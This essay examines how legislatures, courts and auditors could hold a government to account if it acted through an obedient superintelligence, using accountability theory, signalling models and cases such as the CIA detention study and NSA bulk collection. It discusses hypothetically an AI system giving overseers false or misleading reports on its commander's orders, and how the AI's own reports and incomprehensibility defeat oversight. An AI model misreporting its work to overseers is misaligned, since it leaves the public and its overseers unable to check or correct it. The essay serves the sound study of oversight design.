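# Democratic oversight when overseers depend on a superintelligence for information

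## What does it take to hold a government to account?

Democratic oversight means that people outside a government check what it does. Legislators question ministers, auditors examine the accounts, courts review decisions, journalists investigate, and voters decide whether to re-elect the government. All of these overseers need to know what the government has done, and much of that information comes from the government itself. This long-standing problem would become much worse if a government did its work through a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any person or human institution at nearly all intellectual work. The system and the officials whose orders it follows (its "commander") might then be the only ones able to report on that work.

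Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgment is unfavourable.

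The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes merely publishing documents, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise them, and consulting people before a decision, because accountability looks back at what an actor did. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, separates accountability from a non-committal handing over of information. The sanction can be informal, such as a humiliating televised hearing, and it can come from someone other than the body that found the fault. Many audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so their findings have to reach someone who can impose a sanction. They report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

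This reliance on information is old. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the early example of clause 61 of Magna Carta, which in 1215 let twenty-five barons enforce the king's promises by force. Four of them could demand redress from the king, but only for an offence they had learned of.

### A minister and a failed programme

In a hypothetical case, parliament gives a housing minister money to insulate 200,000 homes in three years. Three years later the money has gone, crews have insulated 60,000 homes, and a committee calls the minister in.

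To judge her explanation, the committee needs counts, sums, dates, and some idea of what the ministry knew at each date. Nearly all of that is in the ministry's own files. More generally, Kun writes that a forum can often get detailed information only if the party it is examining cooperates.

Questioning the minister takes a different sort of knowledge, enough to notice a gap in her account. Suppose she blames the price of materials. Members who have seen a builder's invoices can push back, but with only her statement they could do little more than ask her to repeat it. Even a contractor's letter or figures from a neighbouring country might be enough, as long as they did not come from the minister.

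The committee can't judge her without a view about what caused the outcome. Sixty thousand homes is a poor result if supplies were plentiful and perhaps a decent one if a war had cut them off. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" among the things accountability involves. The committee can't observe what a competent ministry would have managed in the same conditions, so it has to estimate it.

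Finally, a forum must decide who should face the consequences. So many officials contribute to a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways around it. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a body, make the person at the top answer for everyone, make any member answer for the whole, or judge each official on his or her own contribution. British-style ministerial responsibility takes the second approach, which requires little information because the committee need not know each official's role. Judging officials individually is fairer but requires by far the most detailed knowledge of the ministry's inner workings.

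Bad information can undermine any of this even when the procedure is followed. If the figure of 60,000 is false, the hearing still takes place, the minister answers, and the members vote. Checking that hearings happen is therefore not enough. Bovens proposes harder tests: whether the arrangement gives elected principals enough information about what their agents do, whether the forum has enough power of inquiry to uncover corruption or mismanagement, and whether officials get the feedback they need to improve.

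### The chain from voters to the AI system

Economists describe this sort of problem in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Information asymmetry means that the agent knows things about the task, or about its own conduct, that the principal does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines the two standard forms. Hidden action arises when the principal cannot observe whether the agent is acting faithfully. Hidden information arises when the principal cannot fully assess the agent's abilities or characteristics before engaging it. In the housing case, the hidden action is inspectors signing off homes they never visited. There was also hidden information if the ministry knew, when it asked for the money, that it had too few inspectors to run the programme.

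In the idealised economic model, the principal-agent problem arises only when the agent's goals differ from the principal's and the agent also knows things the principal doesn't. A principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made serving her the agent's best option, even if their goals diverged. Managing the problem also costs money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the classic accounting by the economists Jensen and Meckling, in which the principal pays for monitoring, the agent pays to show that it can be trusted, and some loss still remains. Spending on audit offices and select committees can be seen as a democracy's monitoring cost.

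A democracy is a chain of many such relationships. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants and agencies. Each group answers to the one that delegated to it, so everyone in the middle is an agent to those above and a principal to those below. Voters' judgment of the government therefore depends on what parliament found out, which depends on what ministers told it, which depends on what officials told ministers.

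Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, argued that parliamentary government may be particularly suited to the problem of hidden information, where the task is to screen people before they take office, but is less certain to solve the problem of hidden action once they are in office. He also listed a lack of transparency among its weaknesses. The principal–agent model does not cover every overseer, because courts and many auditors can call a minister to account without having delegated anything to her. They still need to know what she did as much as parliament does.

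An executive that hands work to an AI system adds a link at the bottom of this chain. The system takes the place of the front-line official, and everyone above relies on the information it reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the permissions a principal gives such an agent as a set of dials. Letting the agent do more without review reduces monitoring but increases the loss when something goes wrong. Inspecting the system's internal states may help less than one would hope. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues, about today's language models, that even a principal who could observe an agent's internal states could not reliably infer its intent from them.

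### What obedience leaves open

An obedient superintelligence is one that reliably follows its authorised commander's instructions, including those about what to say and to whom. Assuming obedience is generous, because it sets aside the fear that the system has aims of its own, the subject of most writing on AI risk, and leaves only the question of information.

AI companies already publish rules about whom their systems should obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority: OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its adjustable ones, then those of developers building on its models, then those of users. Models should obey developers unless a higher rule forbids it. In a companion essay, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants the models to pursue autonomously. A user may not know what instructions the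 developer has given. A legislator who questioned the executive's system would be in the user's position, and the minister would be in the developer's.

The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI's fixed rules bind the model whoever is asking, and the company promises to let users of its own products see the important rules. Anthropic, another developer, moves further from pure obedience. Its *Claude’s Constitution* asks its models not to undermine legitimate human checks on AI, but adds that this "does *not* mean blind obedience", even towards Anthropic. So neither company is trying to build a fully obedient system.

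Suppose an obedient superintelligence ran the crews, payments and inspections in the same housing programme. If the committee asked how many homes had been insulated, the system would give whatever answer the minister had ordered. That answer could be true, true but useless (counting homes where work has "begun"), or false, and the committee couldn't tell which from the answer alone. Parliament could pass a law requiring the minister to order the system to tell the committee the truth, and the system would obey that order just as reliably. But the committee would then have to find out whether she had issued it, and its sources would be the minister and the system.

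*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It argues that an aligned system pursues its objectives because training has in some sense made them its own, whereas a human official may comply only because of rewards and punishments. If a system were reliably aligned to a statute's objectives, overseers would have less to do, and government could drop some of its slower procedures. The article grants that accountability would still matter, since a system can have the wrong objectives or fail at the right ones. The most important question seems to be whose objectives the system has. If a minister departed from the housing statute, a system aligned to the statute would get in the way, while one aligned to the minister would carry out the departure. Overseers would need to know which kind of system they were dealing with, so the hopeful view also depends on someone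 giving them that information.

Nobody has built an obedient superintelligence as of October 2026. Even ordinary systems are not reliably obedient. OpenAI concedes in its 2025 document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rules, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The reason to plan anyway is that the work may take longer than the warning time. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, earlier than in previous surveys. Rost allows that such forecasts do not establish that superintelligence will arrive, but wants the tools for judging proposals to exist before the proposals become urgent. Lawyers have started planning too, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that would produce and enforce law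 as well as be subject to it.

### Believing the commander and believing the system

Two different kinds of dependence are at work in the housing example, and they call for different remedies.

One form of dependence is on the commander, when the committee has to take the minister's word for what she ordered and what came of it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) studies this problem for the algorithms that public bodies and companies use to make decisions about people. It treats the decision-makers as imperfect agents of the public, who defend secrecy by claiming that people would otherwise game the system or that disclosure would give away trade secrets. These claims are sometimes sound, but they can also cover for bias, inefficiency or shirking, so Cofone and Strandburg would neither take them at face value nor leave disclosure to the decision-maker's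 discretion. Similarly, a minister who pleads national security may be right, but the committee cannot tell without seeing some of what she withholds. This kind of opacity is a choice, so a law can reduce it by compelling her to hand over records and testify.

The other is dependence on the system, and here the minister may be no better placed than the committee. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) notes that a politician can examine a human adviser's track record, affiliations and commitments, but cannot inspect the data that went into a language model or the procedures that shaped its answers. The model's biases can also change from one version to the next. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that AI agents do not by default show their users the single-minded loyalty that the law expects of human agents, and that users might not know about the conflict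 of interest.

With a superintelligence, overseers' dependence on the system for information could become permanent. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can see all of it but cannot follow it. Research may overcome opacity, but it is less clear that it would overcome incomprehensibility, because the system's advantage consists partly in reasoning that people cannot do. Rost is writing about an AI that holds limited governing authority of its own, and argues that the parts of accountability would then fail together. An obedient system is a different case, but the distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility still applies, because Rost already assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate.

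Even if the system is obedient, the minister who commands it must still take some of what it tells her on trust. She can order it to report to her truthfully, and by assumption it will, but it can still be mistaken, and she can misread a simplified summary of something too complicated for her to check. In practice, she also couldn't assume the system was obedient and would have to satisfy herself that it was. She could therefore sincerely tell the committee something false, and the committee wouldn't catch the error by looking for lies.

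A remedy for one kind of dependence may therefore do little for the other. If the committee obtained every order the minister gave, it would know what she wanted but would still have to work out what the system did. If engineers proved that the system does exactly as it is told, the minister would no longer have to worry about whether it obeyed her, but the committee still wouldn't know what she had ordered.

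## How can an overseer learn anything from someone who knows more?

Over the past century, sociologists, political scientists and economists have worked out several ways for an overseer to learn from better-informed officials. Each depends on conditions that people usually take for granted, some of which a superintelligence could remove.

### Weber and the right of inquiry

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account in a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, collected in *Political Writings*. He thought officials' power rested on two kinds of knowledge. One is technical expertise, which comes from training. The other is what he called official information, the concrete facts of a case that only officials can get because only they can use the official apparatus. In the housing example, knowing why insulation fails in a damp wall is expertise, while knowing which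 walls the inspectors visited is official information.

To match officials' expertise, Weber wanted parliament to have its own experts cross-examine them under oath, before a commission with the power to summon them. He thought a member's personal acquaintance with an expert was no substitute. To get official information, parliament would need access to files, on-site inspections and, in extreme cases, sworn witnesses. The important thing was to obtain the facts "independently of the good will of the official". The Reichstag, Germany's parliament at the time, had none of these powers, and Weber complained that department heads often answered its questions insultingly.

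Max Weber thought official secrecy ultimately served to protect the administration from control. In a related passage that Harper's (2009) reprinted, he added that a bureaucracy naturally prefers a badly informed and therefore powerless parliament, as long as parliament's ignorance doesn't hurt the bureaucracy's own interests. He still wanted a small committee, sworn to confidentiality, to handle matters such as the wartime submarine question, because hundreds of people had learned of these confidential matters and some had leaked them.

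Weber expected parliament to use its right of inquiry only occasionally, because department heads who knew that a commission could question them under oath would give a proper account beforehand. Without such a parliament, he wrote, a monarch who wants to check his officials has to rely on reports from other officials, and then "everything goes round in circles". A minister who relies only on her ministry to check its own work has the same problem.

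A legal right to information isn't enough without enforcement. Germany's constitutions of 1919 and 1949 both gave parliament a power of inquiry, and Taylor's *Ways of Making You Talk* describes German courts ruling that the executive must answer parliamentary questions properly. In Australia, according to Taylor, enforcement is so weak that the executive often gets away with withholding information it legally owes parliament.

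Weber's remedy depends on the facts existing outside the officials' heads, in files or at sites that an outsider can visit, and on parliament finding experts who can understand them. He acknowledged that a trained official would always have an advantage over his minister, in England as much as in Germany, but he assumed that other people with similar training could question that official.

### Patrols and alarms

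No legislature could read every file, even with a right to all of them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways of using limited attention. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up ways for people to complain, sue or see documents, and then wait for someone to raise the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress relied mostly on alarms and was sensible to do so, because patrols use up time on conduct nobody objects to and miss most of what lies outside the sample. They were responding to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling.

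Patrols are good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare but dangerous ones. Suppose a committee sends people to 60 randomly chosen homes that the housing ministry has listed as insulated. If 5% of the listed homes have no insulation, the visitors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one home in a thousand has a dangerous fault, the chance of finding one is about 6%. The 95% figure assumes that the visitors can tell whether a home is insulated.

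Alarms can catch the rare disaster if it hurts someone who then speaks up. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2017) describes the case of Firestone tyres, whose failures had killed more than a hundred people by the time the American public learned of the problem in 2000. Congress ordered the road-safety agency to set up a system by mid-2002 through which manufacturers would report accident claims. The agency, under new and more industry-friendly leadership, delayed. In 2002 a House subcommittee criticised its administrator at a hearing, and nine months later the agency had finished the first phase. It issued its first recall based on the new data two years after that. One case can't prove that the hearing prompted the agency to act, but it does show an alarm leading to a more durable source of information, a stream of reports from companies outside the agency.

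Fire alarms have their own bias. Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the people who sound them are by definition affected by the agency's decisions. A builder who lost the insulation contract may exaggerate the faults of the builder who won it. Legislators also influence who can sound an alarm by making it easier for favoured groups to reach the agency, and other people's complaints may then go unheard.

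The method assumes that people notice harm, can tell where it came from, and can reach somebody who will listen. A tenant in a cold flat can do all of this, but the prisoners in the secret CIA detention programme that the US Senate later studied mostly could not. The method also works poorly when harm is slow or thinly spread, because nobody suffers enough of it to investigate.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) found scholars divided over whether legislators can oversee expert officials effectively. Some assumed that the officials would systematically mislead legislators, which would make delegation the same as abdication. Others pointed to the large amount of oversight and assumed it was sufficient. Choosing between these views requires knowing what a legislator can learn from a report by someone with their own interests.

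### Why decisions drift to whoever is informed

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Following Weber, they attributed the gap between the two to unequal information. They noted that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

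In their model a principal and an agent must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Some of them are bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the agent does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since she might do worse by overruling him. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

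E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort.

Suppose the principal is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the agent with probability e = 0.9. The principal makes an informed choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the agent is informed, and she approves his proposal. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The agent therefore decides more than three times as often as the principal, even though she could legally overrule him every time.

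Overload and urgency make this worse because both leave the principal less time to find things out. Having several superiors also strengthens the agent, since each superior gains less from stepping in. But close control has drawbacks too. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. He may also tell his principal less if their aims are far apart, because he fears what she will do once she is well informed.

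Rubber-stamping makes sense here only because α is above zero, meaning the two parties partly want the same thing. If the agent's favourite project were bad for the principal on average, the principal would do better to reject every proposal she couldn't check. A parliament that approves a ministry's plans without checking them relies on the same partial agreement, often with no way to estimate α.

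### What a biased adviser can credibly say

In Aghion and Tirole's model the principal either approves a proposal or doesn't, but committees usually want a number, such as how much money a programme needs. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies how much a better-informed adviser can convey when what he says has no direct effect on either side's payoff and the listener can't check it. Economists now call this cheap talk.

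Suppose the housing programme's true need for next year is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest budget the committee could vote. Only the ministry knows this figure. The committee wants to vote exactly what is needed, and its loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the need. The ministry wants b more than is needed, and its loss is the square of the difference between the budget and that higher figure. Both sides know b, the ministry's bias.

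Suppose b = 0.1. The ministry can't credibly report the exact figure. If the committee believed exact figures, the ministry would add 0.1 to each of them. The committee would then learn to subtract 0.1, the ministry would add more, and the committee could no longer learn anything from the numbers.

A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose the ministry says only whether the need is below or above some cut-off a. On hearing "below", the committee votes the average of that range, a/2, and on hearing "above" it votes (1 + a)/2. For the ministry to be honest on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two votes when the need is exactly a. It then wants a + b, which has to lie halfway between the two votes:

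a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3. The committee votes 0.15 if it hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it hears "above 0.3". A ministry that needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". One that needs 0.35 wants 0.45 and truthfully says "above". Three ranges are possible only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. At b = 0.25 the cut-off falls to zero, and the committee votes 0.5 whatever it hears.

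| Ministry's bias (b) | The most it can credibly say | Committee's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | the exact figure | 0 |
| 0.05 | below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | below 0.3 or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | below 0.1 or above 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 0.083 |

These are best-case outcomes. The committee could also ignore the ministry, and then the ministry would have no reason to say anything meaningful.

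The ministry is also worse off when it isn't believed. With b = 0.1, its expected loss is the committee's 0.031 plus b², or about 0.041. If it could bind itself to tell the whole truth, its loss would be 0.01. An official whose aims are close to parliament's therefore has a reason to want a way to prove what he says.

The result depends on the committee knowing the bias. Suppose it believes that b is 0.1 when b is really 0.25. The ministry prefers the higher vote whenever the need is above 0.15, so it says "above 0.3" even when the need is between 0.15 and 0.3. A ministry that needs 0.16 gets 0.65, about four times what it needs, even though the committee responded correctly given what it believed about the ministry.

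### A second adviser, and things that are hard to fake

An overseer can also ask a second expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two fully informed advisers in turn, with the second hearing what the first has said. If both are biased in the same direction, she learns no more than she would from the less biased one alone. If their biases are opposed, consulting both helps her, and letting the first adviser reply can bring out everything they know.

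The housing case shows why. An official in another department who also wants bigger budgets has no motive to correct the ministry's inflated figure. A treasury official who wants to spend less does, and the ministry knows it. But the treasury official needs to know the facts for himself. If he has only the ministry's own spreadsheet, he has a reason to object but no independent evidence to support an objection. He and the ministry must also not strike a deal before the hearing. Proposals for AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge use a similar idea.

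Having evidence the ministry cannot alter changes the problem more than having a second opinion does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk models with another family, begun by the economists Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an independent surveyor has certified how many homes the ministry insulated, between 0 and 200,000, and the ministry can publish the certificate or keep quiet. If the committee took silence to mean an average result, 100,000, every ministry with a better figure would publish. The committee would then take silence to mean about 50,000, so a ministry with 60,000 would publish as well. The same reasoning repeats until only the very worst performers have nothing to gain by publishing, so the committee learns almost everything without having to compel disclosure.

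This works only if the committee knows that the certificate exists and nobody can forge it. There must also be no acceptable reason for withholding it. National security is one such reason, and ministers with bad figures can cite it just as ministers with real secrets do.

### When does an audit deter a lie?

Most official statements are neither cheap talk nor certified fact. An auditor could check them, at some expense, and might find them false. Whether that possibility keeps an official honest can be put as a simple condition. Let p be the chance that an auditor examines the statement, q the chance that the audit exposes it if it is a lie, F the penalty for a liar who is caught, and G what he gains by lying. Lying doesn't pay if

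p × q × F ≥ G.

Suppose auditors examine one statement in five (p = 0.2) and the penalty is ten times the gain (F = 10, G = 1). If the auditors catch nine in ten of the lies they examine (q = 0.9), the left-hand side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8, and the official tells the truth. If the subject becomes harder and the same auditors catch only three in ten, the left-hand side falls to 0.6. The official then does better by lying, as is the case whenever q is below 0.5.

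A legislature can make up for some lost skill. With q at 0.3, it could restore deterrence by auditing at least one statement in three or by raising the penalty to about 17. Once q drops below 0.1, however, even auditing every statement is not enough at the original penalty. Raising the penalty also has limits, since a minister can lose her office only once, and a very harsh penalty would ruin honest officials whenever an auditor made a mistake.

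The condition also makes auditing look more effective by assuming that the official knows the odds, weighs them calmly, and will bear the penalty himself. The problem of many hands suggests that someone else in the ministry may bear it instead. And if hiding one failure would win an election, G could be much larger than 1.

### What legislatures learn in practice

The models don't show how much real legislatures find out. In *Bureaucrats in Congress*, Ban, Park and You studied what US federal officials say when they testify. They counted a statement as analytical if it was factual, objective or could be checked through research. Online workers chose the more analytical statement in each of 43,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train software that scored testimony from 0 to 100. The software's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ones on statements kept back for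 testing.

They then compared periods when the president's party controlled the House with periods of divided government, mostly using House hearings between 1997 and 2012. In 2,218 appearances at hearings on legislation, officials' scores were 3.1% lower under divided government. In oversight hearings under Republican majorities, the drop was 7% to 9.4%. The change was much smaller for witnesses from outside the federal bureaucracy, which counts against the idea that all hearings become less factual under divided government. Career officials and political appointees did not differ significantly.

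This fits the cheap-talk model, in which advisers reveal less as their aims move away from the listener's. The effect is modest, though, and rests on little variation, because control of the House changed within a presidency only twice in those years, in 2007 and 2011. The larger figure for Republican majorities is even weaker evidence, because it compares officials under George W. Bush with officials under Clinton and Obama, and those administrations differed in many other ways. The score also measures a style of speaking, and an official could give a false figure in analytical language.

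Feinstein asked whether congressional hearings change what federal agencies do. He collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies, which he calls infractions, from inspectors' reports, newspaper editorials and lists of problems from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. For each one he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year, and whether it recurred in the following year. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Agencies committed about 656 infractions in an average year, and 239 of those continued or returned the next year. He estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from recurring.

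If that estimate is right, hearings are worth holding. But committees choose their subjects, and they may choose the ones an agency was already likely to fix. An infraction can also drop out of the data because editorial writers lost interest. More importantly, Feinstein's list includes only infractions that an inspector, an auditor or a journalist had already found, so we can't use his study to estimate how much they missed.

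Selin and Moore's *Keeping tabs on the executive* examined one House and one Senate committee from 1999 to 2021, using GAO records, hundreds of committee documents and counts of hearings. It found that oversight happens far more often than the number of hearings suggests. A former staffer told Selin and Moore that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics". The study also found that the executive usually hands over information voluntarily, and that open fights about access are the exception.

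One of their cases shows the quieter work. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed a secret Facebook group in which current and former Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. A House committee investigated without holding a hearing on the group. Its staff read posts and emails, used reports by the department's inspector general, and fought the administration for witnesses and unredacted records. More than two years later, the staff reported that the agency had known about the misconduct for years before the public did. The posts were good evidence partly because the agents had written them for one another, with no committee in mind.

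Selin and Moore also list legally required agency reports among the common tools of oversight. Counting these reports doesn't show how much legislators learn from them. Measuring that would be hard, because it would require knowing what the agencies had left out.

Whatever legislatures do manage to learn by these methods depends on a few assumptions:

- The overseer knows roughly which way its informant leans, and how far.
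- Some of the evidence is hard to forge, and the overseer knows that it exists.
- Auditors can recognise a false account when they examine one.
- People outside the agency notice when it does harm, and can get someone to listen.

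## What happened when overseers of secret programmes relied on the agencies they oversaw?

Those assumptions are hardest to meet when the work is secret. Few outsiders know a secret programme exists, the agency holds nearly all the records, and fire alarms seldom go off because the people affected often can't complain or don't know about the programme. Secret government is therefore the nearest human precedent for a government that works through a superintelligence. In three American cases and one British one, overseers with legal powers and security clearances had to learn what an agency was doing mainly from the agency itself, and the results were very different.

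### The Senate reads the CIA's files

The CIA began secretly detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002. For four years it briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, its main overseer in that chamber. Senator Dianne Feinstein (2014), in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech she gave as the committee's chairman, recalled that the other members got their first briefing in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced the programme to the public. (She is not the Feinstein who studied congressional hearings.)

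In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. The committee hadn't known the tapes existed. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, assured members that the cables officers had written about the interrogations were a more than adequate substitute, and he offered to let the committee read them. A few staff members did, and by early 2009 they had found that the treatment of detainees was far harsher than the CIA had described. The committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study.

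The committee wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, as in earlier investigations. The CIA instead offered a separate computer network in a building it leased in Virginia. CIA contractors read every page more than once before the committee's staff saw it. The files eventually ran to more than six million pages and came with no index. Between mid-2009 and the end of 2012, the staff had to get through about 150,000 pages a month. They could not have done this without a search tool, which the CIA also supplied.

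Because the agency ran the network, it could also remove documents it had already provided. In 2010 the staff noticed that some were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. They first denied it, then blamed technicians, then claimed that the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The agency eventually apologised.

Staff members had meanwhile found drafts of an internal CIA summary of the same records, known as the Panetta review after the director at the time. Feinstein said that the CIA acknowledged significant wrongdoing in it, and that she didn't know whether the agency had supplied it on purpose, by accident or through a whistleblower. In June 2013 the agency formally disputed parts of the committee's study, including points it had conceded in its own review. Most of the drafts had disappeared from the network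 by then, but the staff had printed copies and moved some to a safe in the Senate.

In January 2014 John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, told Feinstein that CIA personnel had searched the committee's part of the network to see whether it had the review. The agency's top lawyer also reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein was a party to the dispute, but the CIA's own inspector general supported her main claim. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) concluded that five employees, two lawyers and three technicians, had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. It also found that the crimes report was based on inaccurate information, that the three technicians had not been candid with investigators, and that security officers had read some of the Senate staff's emails. Brennan conceded the improper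 access in a letter that appears in VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation.

The committee still established a great deal. Feinstein (2014) described its main test in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, her speech releasing a 500-page summary that December. The staff took 20 cases that the CIA had cited as successes of its coercive methods, such as stopping a plot or catching a terrorist, and compared each with the agency's records. None held up, because in every case the government already had the information from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played no part, or there was no serious plot. The staff also found emails showing that the CIA destroyed the tapes shortly after its lawyers worried that Congress might learn of them.

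This is a good method because it depends on the agency's officers having been reasonably accurate when they wrote to one another, not on the agency being honest with the committee. But the staff interviewed nobody, because the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation and the CIA would not tell its employees to take part. They used transcripts of interviews that the inspector general and the agency's historians had conducted. The committee's vice chairman withdrew the minority from the study, the final vote was 9 to 6, and the CIA continued to dispute important findings. The public got a summary twelve years after the programme began and almost six years after it ended.

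### A court that couldn't check, and a senator who couldn't speak

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom. Because most of the callers were not suspected of anything, the court let analysts search the records only for numbers they had specific reasons to connect with terrorism. The court could not watch the analysts, so it required the government to report on compliance whenever the government asked to renew the programme.

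The NSA automatically compared incoming records with an "alert list" of telephone numbers. In the first report, in August 2006, the government wrongly claimed that the numbers on the list had met the required standard or had been in direct contact with a number that had. It repeated this claim in later reports for more than two years. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton noted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009, about 11%, had met the standard.

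Walton thought that one of the NSA's explanations, that some staff believed the rule covered only "archived" records, strained credulity. Another, that no single person fully understood how the system worked, is more plausible and in some ways more worrying. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft of the first report and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the mistake. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records without realising it. The NSA changed its software to prevent this, but two analysts then searched for another 280 unapproved numbers. Walton concluded that "no one inside or outside of the NSA" could be sure that it was following the rules.

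The court thus depended on an agency that didn't understand its own system. A sincere minister might similarly pass on a superintelligence's mistakes. Walton used the court's power to bar the NSA from searching the records unless the court approved each search or a life was in immediate danger. But he let the collection continue, partly because the government insisted that it was vital. He had reason to doubt that claim, since the results the government cited included only three new preliminary FBI investigations in almost three years.

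The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]* records that the Justice Department reported the violations, which contradicted several officials' sworn statements. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hadn't uncovered any of them itself. By 2013, when it issued its *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order*, the court was also reading reports filed every 30 days and a summary of a meeting at which executive officials assessed compliance. Walton told The Washington Post that August that the court was still "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received.

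Some legislators knew about the bulk collection, but voters did not. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but he couldn't correct it in public without revealing a secret.

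Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists. Two NSA programmes became public within two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* (2013). Clapper then apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer. By then the public had gone seven years without being told. Wyden already had the facts during the hearing, so he needed permission to share them with people who could act on them, rather than more information.

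### The committee that had to be told everything

Congress had once given an overseer much stronger rights. In 1946 it created the Atomic Energy Commission to run America's nuclear programme and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine members from each chamber, and the law required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed".

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how unusual this arrangement was. The joint committee averaged about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could hire experts at whatever salary it chose and use the commission's own personnel and facilities. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to keep the committee informed to the Defense Department, for its atomic work, and required every other agency to answer the committee's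 requests on the subject. The committee also learned of some decisions before they took effect. From 1951, for example, a proposal to share atomic secrets with another country had to be before the committee for 30 days, which gave it a chance to object.

The committee had to defend its legal right to information. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld information, arguing that his advice to the President was confidential. The committee fought him, and in 1958 he declined another term. It agreed to confirm his successor only after the nominee gave assurances about how he would run the commission. Despite the statute, the committee had been fairly passive until late 1949, and the Congressional Research Service attributes its later strength to personalities and circumstances as well as to law.

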